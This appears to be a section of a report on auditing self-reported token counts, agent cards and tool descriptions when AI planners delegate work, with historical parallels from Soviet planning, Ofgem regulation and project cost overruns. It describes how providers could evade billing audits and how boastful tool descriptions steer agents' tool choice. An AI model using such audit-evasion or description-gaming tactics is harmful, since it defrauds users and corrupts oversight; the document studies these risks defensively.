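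It is hard to estimate from a prompt and its answer how much reasoning a model did. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict the length of the reasoning on four sets of problems, and the predictions were within 25 percent of the true length in only 20 to 29 percent of cases. A quote obtained in advance also gives the planner little basis for disputing a bill, because agents forecast their own token use poorly.

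Multi-agent services can also charge for model and tool calls that the user never sees. A provider could report calls that never happened, or it could split the work into needless steps and carry them out. Checking the number of calls would not expose the needless steps, because the count would be correct.

### A test that accumulates evidence

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose that a trusted third party test providers for overcounting. The auditor sends the provider a series of ordinary prompts. For each answer it works out how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and compares this with the provider's count:

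evidence = tokens reported − average tokens for the same text

It then updates a running balance, which starts at 1:

new balance = old balance × (1 + w × evidence)

where w is a small positive weight. The balance works like the money of a gambler who bets that the provider is overcounting. If the provider is honest, the evidence averages zero and the bets are fair, so the expected balance stays at 1. A gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The auditor therefore flags the provider when the balance passes 20, and the risk of wrongly accusing an honest provider is at most 5 percent. This holds even though the auditor looks at the balance after every answer and stops as soon as it has enough evidence.

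For the Llama model in the experiments, w was 0.07. If a provider added two tokens to every answer and the evidence was always exactly 2, the balance would grow by 14 percent with each answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, it would take 45 answers. Real evidence is noisier. In experiments with simulated providers, the test detected the dishonest ones within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each. The auditor can also use old bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit starts.

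To compute the average, the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can get these for a model whose weights are public. For other models, the provider would have to grant access or a regulator would have to require it. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances.

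### Audits that rely on the provider's evidence

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider and tried to get past three recent audits. In the most permissive setting, they overstated hidden reasoning by 1,469 percent on average without detection, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. They reached 247 percent against an audit trained on data from the provider to predict the length of hidden reasoning. They still reached 50.85 percent against Velasco and colleagues' test, in which the auditor can read all the reasoning.

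Hoque and colleagues trace all three failures to the same two weaknesses. Each audit checks something related to the token count instead of the count itself, and the provider supplies or influences the evidence. Nisan and Ronen's rule for paying machines after the work had the same weakness, because a machine that keeps its own log can pad it. Passing the statistical test shows only that the balance stayed below the threshold, and that can happen even when the total bill is too high. The overcharging in this experiment went undetected over 1,000 answers, which doesn't contradict the proof behind the test. The proof guarantees only eventual detection, and if the weight is constant, it also requires that the evidence not vary too much.

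These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but they contain no evidence that any provider overcounts. Overcounting would usually break the provider's terms of service and risk its reputation. Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have cheated when customers couldn't check what they were buying, and that small providers have less reputation to lose. Hoque and colleagues studied only three audits and don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

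The strongest remedy Hoque and colleagues discuss is to have protected hardware count the tokens and sign a receipt, so that the bill no longer depends on the provider's own count. This is enough when the user can see the text. When the reasoning is hidden, the provider could feed the hardware text that the model never produced, so someone also has to prove that the tokens came from the actual computation, or a third party has to run the job again. Hoque and colleagues did not build these methods, and the cost of using them on a large scale is unknown.

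A less demanding measure is to keep the check unpredictable. In one of the audits, choosing the scoring model only after the provider had committed to its evidence reduced the pass rate for fabricated material from 73 percent to at most 28 percent. That would deter a provider that stands to lose something if caught, but it would not make the bills accurate.

### What a listing verifies

A planner that picks components from a public directory relies on their self-reports before it receives any bill. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent's server publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), version 1.0.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for the card. The provider can choose to sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered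 it since. It doesn't show that the agent can do the work, because a provider can sign a false claim.

*Beyond DNS* (2025) describes the attributes on these cards as self-declared. It proposes a richer record with signed credentials, which could include attributes that a third party has audited. The issuer could revoke these credentials within a second, which would help when a provider changes the model behind a listing, provided somebody notices the change.

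The Model Context Protocol leaves even more to the provider. A model choosing a tool receives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and its input format. Software can check that a request matches that format, but providers can write whatever they like in the description.

Few people can catch a bad tool description. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, more than anyone could review by hand. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use such tools and found that only 37.2 percent stop for approval before a tool runs. In most of the others, the language model can call any enabled tool on its own.

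### How wording changes which tool a model picks

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how easily a description sways that judgment. For each of 258 requests that needed one tool, they gave the model two copies of the tool that differed only in name and description, one with the original description and one with an edited version. They ran every request with the tools in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent.

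The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. The two figures can add up to more than 100 because a model may call both.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1: edited, original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited, original |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool and the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| It is actively maintained | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
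| Google developed it | 66.7%, 46.5% | 37.4%, 37.6% |
| Over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9%, 45.0% | 38.2%, 37.8% |
| An example of how to use it | 47.3%, 41.9% | 46.7%, 29.3% |

Any provider can add the sentence in the first row for free, whatever its tool is like. In the theory of cheap talk, a planner that understood this would ignore the sentence. Both models instead used the tool with the sentence more than seven times as often as the original. The usage example, the only addition that helps a model use the tool properly, had much less effect on GPT-4.1. Combining several edits raised use to more than 11 times that of the original.

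The advantage depends on rivals not doing the same. Across ten models, a tool with the boastful sentence beat the original 81.8 to 7.3 percent, but it narrowly lost to a tool with the combined edits, 36.8 to 38.3 percent. If most providers wrote this way, the boasting would largely cancel out, and a provider with a plain description would get little work.

The tools in these tests were identical, so the model's choice did no harm. But if a tool with a self-promoting description succeeded 60 percent of the time and a plainly described one 90 percent, the same preference would lower the planner's success rate. A planner that sent about 88 percent of its jobs to the promoted tool, as GPT-4.1 did in the first row, would succeed in about 64 percent of them, compared with 75 percent if it chose at random. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep its preference after seeing the tool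 fail. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, and such descriptions may influence newer models less.

Wording also affects whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model Phi-4 called the same tool in 45, 92 or 77 percent of its attempts at graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it saw. The description's position in the prompt also mattered. The planner's developer controls that position and the order of the tools, and could shuffle the order so that no provider benefits from being first. A program could also rewrite every description in one plain format before the model reads it. This would remove the boasting, but not false claims about what a tool does.

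### Whether descriptions match behaviour

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared the descriptions of publicly available tools with their code and found mismatches, some involving unsafe behaviour that the description didn't reveal. The study doesn't accuse individual developers, because a mismatch can be an honest error, as when someone updates the code and forgets the description.

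Comparing a tool's description with its code does not measure how well the tool performs. The code may do what the description says and still return wrong answers a third of the time, especially if the tool relies on a language model. No published study appears to have compared the claims on agent cards with how often the agents do what the cards claim.

Many listed services are hard to test because they don't run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that researchers can't simply launch most published servers (the programs that offer the tools). The largest attempt it describes collected 64,611 servers and used AI agents to repair them, after which 37,288 worked well enough to test. Results from those servers may not hold for the rest. An earlier survey, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), classed over half of 8,401 projects as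 low-value or abandoned, so a service may stay listed after it stops working.

### A proposal for checked delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how a planner could delegate work without relying on such listings. Under this approach, the planner hands over a job only if it can verify the result. If a job is too subjective or too expensive to check, the planner divides it into smaller jobs until each one fits an available check, such as an automated test. In Mittal's contract review example, the planner could ask for the exact clause behind each line of the summary and compare the two, instead of judging the summary as a whole. Some work probably can't be divided this way, and parts that each pass a test may still fit together badly.

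Components then bid for the jobs in open markets. The planner checks their skills through digital certificates and signs a contract that sets the required performance, verification method, monitoring and penalties. The contract also protects the component, for instance by compensating it if the planner cancels the job.

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify finished work. The planner can inspect it directly or pay a third party to do so. The component can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program on particular data. Or several agents can judge the work, with a reward for those in the majority. The last method, like other payments for agreement, can't catch mistakes the agents share. A cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not that its output was any good.

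The component also posts a stake before it starts. The work counts as accepted unless the planner objects within a set period and puts up a matching sum. A panel of people or AI agents settles disputes that software can't. The planner doesn't have to check every job, but as with random audits, the less often it catches bad work, the larger the stake has to be. The stake doesn't protect against errors that the planner never notices, and if an error comes to light after the period ends, the component loses only reputation.

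The simplest reputation system that Tomašev and colleagues propose is a permanent public record of each component's completed jobs, with their costs and results. A component could improve its record by accepting only easy jobs, so they suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular kinds of work, such as translating legal documents. A planner would still need to know how far to trust the signers, since one company could create many false identities that vouch for each other. Planners can also lie by reporting false failures to damage a competitor. A third kind of score would reflect how clearly a component explains its work and whether it follows safety rules.

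Components with little reputation would face spending limits and closer supervision, both of which would ease as their records grew. This resembles Hua and Watson's advice to start small, though the proposal doesn't specify how quickly the limits should rise.

Long chains of delegation make verification harder. Suppose a planner hires an agent to draft a contract, and that agent hires another to translate part of it. The planner has no agreement with the translator. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the drafting agent check the translation, sign a report on its quality and the resources used, and be liable to the planner for any mistakes. The signed report is another self-report, from a party that benefits if the work passes, so they also propose that an independent body certify the drafting agent's methods of checking.

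The contracts and checks take time and money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this may be more than a short, low-risk job is worth. They also accept that components competing on price will have an incentive to skip both. They suggest compulsory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions. The paper describes a design, so the cost of the checks and the number of false claims they would catch have yet to be measured.

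## Records from human planners who relied on reported costs

Governments and regulators relied on other people's claims about cost and capacity long before anyone delegated work to AI agents. Their records cover years of repeated dealings and billions in spending, while the experiments on AI agents are short. But a record usually contains only the claim and the result, so researchers have to infer what the person making the claim believed.

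### Factories that hid their capacity

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and a share of scarce materials. Managers earned bonuses for meeting the target, so they benefited from low targets and generous supplies. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed research in Stalin-era archives. Planners got most of their information from producers, who had reason to exaggerate the inputs they needed and understate what they could make.

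The Soviet minister of heavy industry once asked how his factories had met their production plans in full with half the supplies they requested. An official replied that he had found them at 102 percent of plan with 40 percent of the supplies, and that the previous year's figures were almost the same. Exaggerated requests may not explain the whole gap, because factories also got materials through unofficial trades. Ministries left clearer evidence of misreporting. They often proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning commission, while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories, which suggest what the ministries really thought possible.

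Stalin held Gosplan responsible only for honest reporting, not for production, so that it had less reason to distort the figures. But Gosplan could carry out only occasional audits.

### A bonus for an accurate pledge

In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus scheme meant to make factories reveal their capacity. As Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, explained in 1976, the scheme had three stages. The planners first set a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The factory then pledged an output of its own, and a higher pledge raised the bonus. After production, the factory earned a little more for each unit above its pledge and lost a larger amount for each unit below it. With rates of 0.4 for raising the pledge, 0.2 for beating it and 0.6 for missing it:

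bonus = tentative bonus + 0.4 × (pledge − tentative target) + 0.2 × units above the pledge − 0.6 × units below the pledge

Suppose a factory can make 100 units, its tentative target is 80 and its tentative bonus is 10.

| Pledge | Bonus promised | Adjustment after production | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14 | +2 | 16 |
| 100 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 110 | 22 | −6 | 16 |

A unit that the factory makes but didn't pledge earns it 0.2 instead of 0.4. If the factory pledges a unit it can't make, it earns 0.4 and then loses 0.6. Either way, the factory loses 0.2 for each unit of misstatement. The penalty per unit is therefore the same for small lies as for large ones, whereas the Brier score hardly penalises small lies.

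If the factory is unsure how much it can make, it does best with a pledge for which:

chance of meeting the pledge = (rate for missing − rate for raising) ÷ (rate for missing − rate for beating)

With the rates above, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, so the factory pledges an output it expects to reach half the time. If the planners raised the rate for missing to 1.0, it would pledge an output it expected to reach three times in four. The planners can thus choose how cautious the pledges are. Weitzman recommends setting the three rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the cost of an unexpected shortage. He adds that a government could use the same formula to get honest cost estimates from contractors. A planner could likewise ask an AI component to pledge a token budget.

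The formula works only if the planners know how much the factory made, and Soviet output figures were not always reliable. *Forging Success* (2009), a study of false accounting by Soviet managers between 1943 and 1962, opens with a remark that false reports of output were "a system" and rarely led to criminal penalties. Managers could also inflate output figures without inventing goods, because planners added up different products at fixed prices. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) found that producers inflated the plan prices of new products. The price rules limited this practice but didn't end it.

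Weitzman wrote while factories were still switching to the scheme. He mentions reports that some had trouble understanding it and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it, and he reserves judgment on how well it would work. The archives that Gregory and Harrison survey end at Stalin's death in 1953, so they don't show how well it worked either, and the case for the scheme rests on the algebra.

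### The ratchet effect

The algebra also assumes that a factory considers only the current plan. Weitzman's factory gains 0.4 for every unit the planners cut from its tentative target, so it has a strong interest in how they set the target. If they base it on past results, good results make the next target harder to beat, which economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose the planners set next year's tentative target at this year's output and leave the tentative bonus unchanged. A factory that pledges and makes 100 this year instead of 90 earns 4 more now and 4 less next year. The extra 10 units take effort, so the factory is better off hiding the capacity.

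The 1971 scheme was meant to fix targets and rates for five years at a time, which reduces the problem but still gives a factory a strong reason to hide capacity in the final year. If the planners base the next five targets on that year's output, a factory that hides 10 units loses 4 that year and then gains 4 in each of the next five. It has no such reason in the earlier years.

Factories also had to believe that the planners would leave the targets alone. The scheme's instructions contained vague provisions for changing them in extraordinary situations. Gregory and Harrison report that Stalin-era ministries labelled nearly all their plans "draft" or "preliminary", and that searches of the ministry archives had found only one final annual plan. An encyclopedia article, *Ratchet Effect*, reports that reformers lengthened the plan period to five years under perestroika. The ratchet effect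 persisted, and meeting annual output targets remained the main way to earn a bonus.

Economists have disagreed about how strong the effect was. In 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies that East German planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance, and that Granick's Soviet sources show ratcheting too. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question the claim that managers who face a ratchet will produce below capacity.

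Ratcheting also affected what producers asked for. Planners filled only 15 percent of vehicle orders in 1932 but almost 90 percent by early 1937. Gregory and Harrison say growing supply does not explain such a rapid change. Buyers had learned that each year's allocation would start from the last one, so they stopped asking for much more. Their orders came to match what they received, and planners could learn little from them about who needed the vehicles.

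The same incentive can arise outside a socialist economy. If a planner bases next month's token budget on this month's use, the vendor has a reason not to look too efficient.

### Ofgem's menu of contracts

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, decides in advance how much each gas and electricity network company may spend over several years. A company that spends less keeps part of the difference, so it gains by forecasting higher costs than it expects if the forecast raises its allowance.

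Ofgem tried to remove this incentive with the Information Quality Incentive, a menu of contracts from which a company chose by submitting a forecast. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a decision by the UK competition authority on an appeal against Ofgem, describes the version for local electricity networks that Ofgem settled in November 2014. If Ofgem's own estimate of a company's efficient spending is 100, then:

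allowance = 75 + 0.25 × forecast

payoff = share × (allowance − actual spending) + upfront payment

The share is the part of any saving that the company keeps, or of any overspend that it pays. It is 60 percent for a forecast of 100 and drops by half a percentage point for each point the forecast rises. The upfront payment also falls as the forecast rises, and eventually becomes a penalty. The table shows rounded payoffs for a company that expects to spend 100 and does so.

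| Forecast | Allowance | Share | Gain from the allowance | Upfront payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment makes an honest forecast the most profitable choice, at this level of spending and at others. Without it, the company would do best to forecast 130. A company that expects to spend 120 loses 9.3 if it says so and 10.3 if it forecasts 100. It will overspend any allowance on the menu, so it prefers a contract under which it bears a smaller share of the overspend. A company with low costs expects to make savings, so it prefers a contract that gives it a larger share of them.

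The incentive to forecast accurately is weak when a forecast is already close to the truth. The slope of the shares implies that a forecast wrong by d points costs the company about d² ÷ 400, which is 0.25 for an error of 10 and 0.06 for an error of 5. The menu also compares each forecast with Ofgem's estimate, which drew on the companies' own plans. An honest company gets 1.7 if its costs equal Ofgem's estimate and −1.2 if they are 5 percent higher. Persuading Ofgem to raise its estimate by 5 percent could therefore be worth about 3, far more than the penalty for a small exaggeration. One company's influence on the estimate was limited, but the 14 local networks belonged to only six groups.

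Ofgem approved one group's plans early and gave it an upfront reward of 2.5 percent of its total spending. The other five groups submitted final forecasts between 3.8 and 13.4 percent above Ofgem's estimates. If they spent what they forecast, all five would make a net loss under the scheme, the largest about £345 million. These figures don't show whether the menu worked, because the forecasts may have been padded, or they may have been honest and Ofgem's estimates too low. Ofgem also had no comparison group without the menu.

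Ofgem also changed the menu after the companies had submitted their plans. It had set the upfront payment so that a company with a forecast of 100 would get no reward and no penalty. It then lowered its cost estimates, partly to allow for savings from newer grid technology, and found that none of the five groups would earn a reward. So it moved the break-even point to 102.9, which reduced penalties and cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas, an energy supplier, objected that the change could not improve plans already written and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to forecast well in future if it removed the rewards after seeing their plans. But in 2013 it had refused to relax the menu, saying this would help every company "without changing the incentives".

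Ofgem replaced the menu for the next round of price controls. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision* says that Ofgem proposed to set each company's share according to Ofgem's confidence in its estimate of the company's costs, and to reward good business plans through a separate Business Plan Incentive. The weak penalties and the companies' influence on the estimates would both be good reasons for the change. The new approach relies less on companies choosing the right contract and more on the regulator's own evidence and judgment. Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem kept the Business Plan Incentive for the gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution controls that run from April 2026 to March 2031. Some companies' assessments changed noticeably between the draft and final decisions, mainly in the part covering costs.

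### Error or lying in public works

The companies Ofgem regulates gained from high cost forecasts, but the promoter of a new railway or bridge usually gains from a low one, because it makes approval more likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, comparing each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

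| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the estimates in 86 percent of projects, and the estimates did not improve over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. They also reject optimism as the main cause, because a whole profession would have had to keep fooling itself for decades. The remaining explanations are self-interest and politics. In the 1980s, American transit planners told Martin Wachs in interviews that they had had to "cook" forecasts to get projects started.

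Flyvbjerg and colleagues judge a project's cost against its early estimate because the decision to build depends on that estimate. Promoters object that early estimates are bound to be rough and that projects change after approval. For example, a railway that later gains safer crossings is no longer the project that was priced. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out foreseeable costs. The prospectus for the Channel Tunnel called 10 percent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

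The study covers only projects that went ahead, which weakens the argument from bias. If officials always chose the project with the lowest estimate from three that would actually cost the same, the chosen estimate would be too low seven times in eight, even if all the estimates were honest. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, comes close to the observed 86 percent, although real approvals are less simple. The sample alone can't separate it from lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not given final proof of lying, since that would require evidence of intentions. The dispute was still going in 2019, when Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors published an article on "De-bunking 'Fake News'", which *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites.

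A planner can correct the estimates without settling the dispute. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that nobody can predict which problems a particular project will have, but past projects show how much such problems usually cost. In reference class forecasting, the planner collects comparable past projects and adjusts the new estimate by their overruns. Suppose a railway's promoter estimates 100 and a road's promoter estimates 115. Adding the average overrun for each type of project raises the railway to 145 and the road to 138, so the road becomes the cheaper option. If rail overruns roughly follow a bell curve, the planner would need to budget about 177 for the railway to keep the chance of exceeding the budget to one in five.

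The correction works for both errors and lies, but only until promoters learn of it and lower their estimates further. The planner could avoid this by forecasting from facts the promoter can't easily change, such as the length of track and tunnel. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors.

### Managers who report honestly at a cost

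In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell a subject the exact cost, so a gap between cost and report is a deliberate misreport. Accounting researchers typically ask a subject to play a manager who knows what a project will cost, requests a budget and keeps whatever is left over. For example, if the cost is 50 and the largest permitted request is 60, a subject who cares only about money will request 60.

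Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that subjects gave up money to report costs more honestly. In this kind of experiment, many subjects lie less than would earn them the most money. The theory of cheap talk does not predict this, because it assumes people have no aversion to lying itself.

Some of this honesty may come from wanting to appear honest. In *Honest Lies*, subjects predicted die rolls under a proper scoring rule and then reported the results themselves. A subject willing to lie about the result could have made a confident prediction and then reported a match. Subjects cheated when reporting results, but they hardly biased their predictions. Ninety-five percent gave up money to appear honest, while only 44 percent showed a preference for honesty itself. Once subjects had made themselves appear honest, they cheated as much as possible.

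Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the gain from a padded budget, perhaps because sharing it made the lie easier to justify. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, stronger incentive pay made subjects less truthful, and honest peers made them more truthful. More effective audits made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if people consider only money when deciding whether to lie.

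These laboratory findings depend on human motives, such as guilt, concern for others and the wish to look honest. AI components may have learned similar habits from human writing and later training. About half of Zhou and colleagues' agents passed up a profitable exaggeration under the plain Brier score, but a planner would have to test each model for this restraint.

The ratchet effect and the incentives in Ofgem's menu apply to any vendor that controls a component and responds to payoffs, whatever its model is like. Selection also favours low estimates whether a person or a program makes them. Human motives still matter when people at the vendor write a component's listing or set its prices. These people share the gain from an inflated claim with their coworkers, and Church and colleagues found that people are less honest when others share the gain.
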